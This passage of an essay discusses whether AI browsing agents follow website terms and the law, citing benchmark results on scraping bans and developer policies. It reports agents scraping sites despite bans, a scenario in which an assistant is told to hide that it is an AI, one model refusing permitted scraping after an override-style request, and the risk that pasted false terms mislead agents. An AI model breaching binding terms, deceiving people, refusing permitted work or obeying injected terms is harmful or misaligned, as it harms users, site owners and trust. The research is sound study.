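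The probability is hard to estimate. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict how a court would decide, provided that it doesn't count on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. A browsing agent therefore shouldn't treat a ban as less likely to be binding because the shop can't detect the visit. Predictions will be rough because hardly anyone sues over a purchase as small as a coffee filter, so judges rarely rule on such questions. Any calculation of this kind also requires accepting that a law-following agent might sometimes take an action it thinks may be illegal, which O'Keefe and colleagues do accept.

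The result depends on the assumption that the shop closes accounts only over binding terms. If the shop closes them at its own discretion, as Amazon's conditions allow, the user faces the $10 cost whether or not the ban is binding. The agent should then stop even at 10 percent, because $10 is more than the task is worth.

The calculation also values a promise only at its market price. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself will want to give the breach more weight, but no market price shows how much. The calculation counts the shop's lost advertising only if the ban is binding, because it assumes the shop otherwise has no claim to the user's attention. It leaves out any deception and the public benefit of price comparison.

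It also doesn't show how the risk grows with the number of users. If a developer's agents make a million such purchases for users who were all sent the same email, a single court ruling could settle the question for all of them. At 10 percent, the purchases have a 90 percent chance of creating $8 million in value and a 10 percent chance of causing a net loss of $9 million. The average is still favorable, but a cautious developer might ask the shop first.

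### What developers have told their models

Developers' published rules have included a general duty to obey the law. In its 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training Claude, Anthropic instructed the model to prefer the response least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI said they must comply with applicable laws and not directly take illegal actions. O'Keefe and colleagues consider both small steps toward law-following AI, though they think it unclear how well the models obeyed these rules.

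Neither instruction settles what an agent should do in Case 2. The agent may buy the filter if "illegal" means criminal, but should refuse if the word covers any act that a court could hold someone liable for. A developer could resolve this by adding a sentence about contracts.

Developers also publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* used models to judge whether such policies allowed a set of test scenarios. In one, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The models found no scenario that any developer's policy clearly allowed. Policies this broad give an agent little guidance, but they make it easier for a developer to say afterwards that the customer broke the rules.

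O'Keefe and colleagues say that a legal duty to make agents law-following could fall on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use them. Imperial and colleagues think it might be appropriate to require developers to act, for example by putting instructions about compliance in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Users tend to write short requests and often lack the legal knowledge to add such instructions themselves. Requiring developers to act seems right for browsing agents, because the developer chooses the general rule and the user may not know it exists.

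Some participants at the Cambridge workshop thought ordinary liability would give private companies enough reason to behave well, without special rules about design. Others doubted it because insurers may end up paying the claims. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that insurance seems not to have led companies to adopt much better cybersecurity practices.

### What agents do when a site forbids them

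A rule is of little use if agents can't follow it. In their scraping test, Imperial and colleagues worded the request in eight ways, from a plain instruction to a warning that ignoring the terms might breach a contract or violate the CFAA.

The table gives the percentage of websites with a scraping ban that each agent did not scrape under three of the requests. The last row covers human volunteers, who decided whether to press a button that would scrape a site.

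| Agent's model | Request with links to the terms and robots.txt | Request with their full text and a legal warning | Request to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
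| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Human volunteers | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Given the links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8 percent of the time, so its low score in the first column wasn't due to a failure to look. Claude's near-perfect score in the last column is weak evidence that it can tell which sites have a ban, because the instruction to ignore the terms seems to have made it refuse even on sites without one.

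Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations to find out why agents went ahead. The agents gave a reason in 535 of them. In almost 70 percent of those, the agent disregarded the terms after finding that robots.txt allowed the visit. In another 18.5 percent, it misread the terms as giving permission. In fewer than 1 percent, it treated the terms as not legally binding. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior, but these reasons don't suggest that the agents were deliberately following a rule about which terms count.

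The 180 volunteers were more cautious but not very discerning. Given the plain request, they declined to scrape 48.9 percent of the sites with a ban and 38.9 percent of the sites without one. On sites with a ban, volunteers who opened the terms complied 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for those who didn't.

When the request included the full text and a warning, Claude almost stopped checking the sites themselves. It opened robots.txt in 1.6 percent of cases instead of every time. Imperial and colleagues warn that someone could therefore mislead an agent by pasting in false terms.

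Another benchmark, *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026), attaches 3,057 short policies to 375 web tasks, an average of about eight each, to measure whether businesses can trust an agent with their work. These policies resemble an employer's instructions more than a website's terms, so an agent that follows them well might still have trouble finding a clause in a shop's conditions or working out whether its user accepted it.

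The scraping test also has a legal limitation, because it measures whether agents obey posted terms, including terms that don't bind the user, as in Case 1. A developer that wanted its agent to obey only binding terms would need a test in which some users have accepted a site's ban and others haven't. An agent would pass only if it treated the two groups differently.
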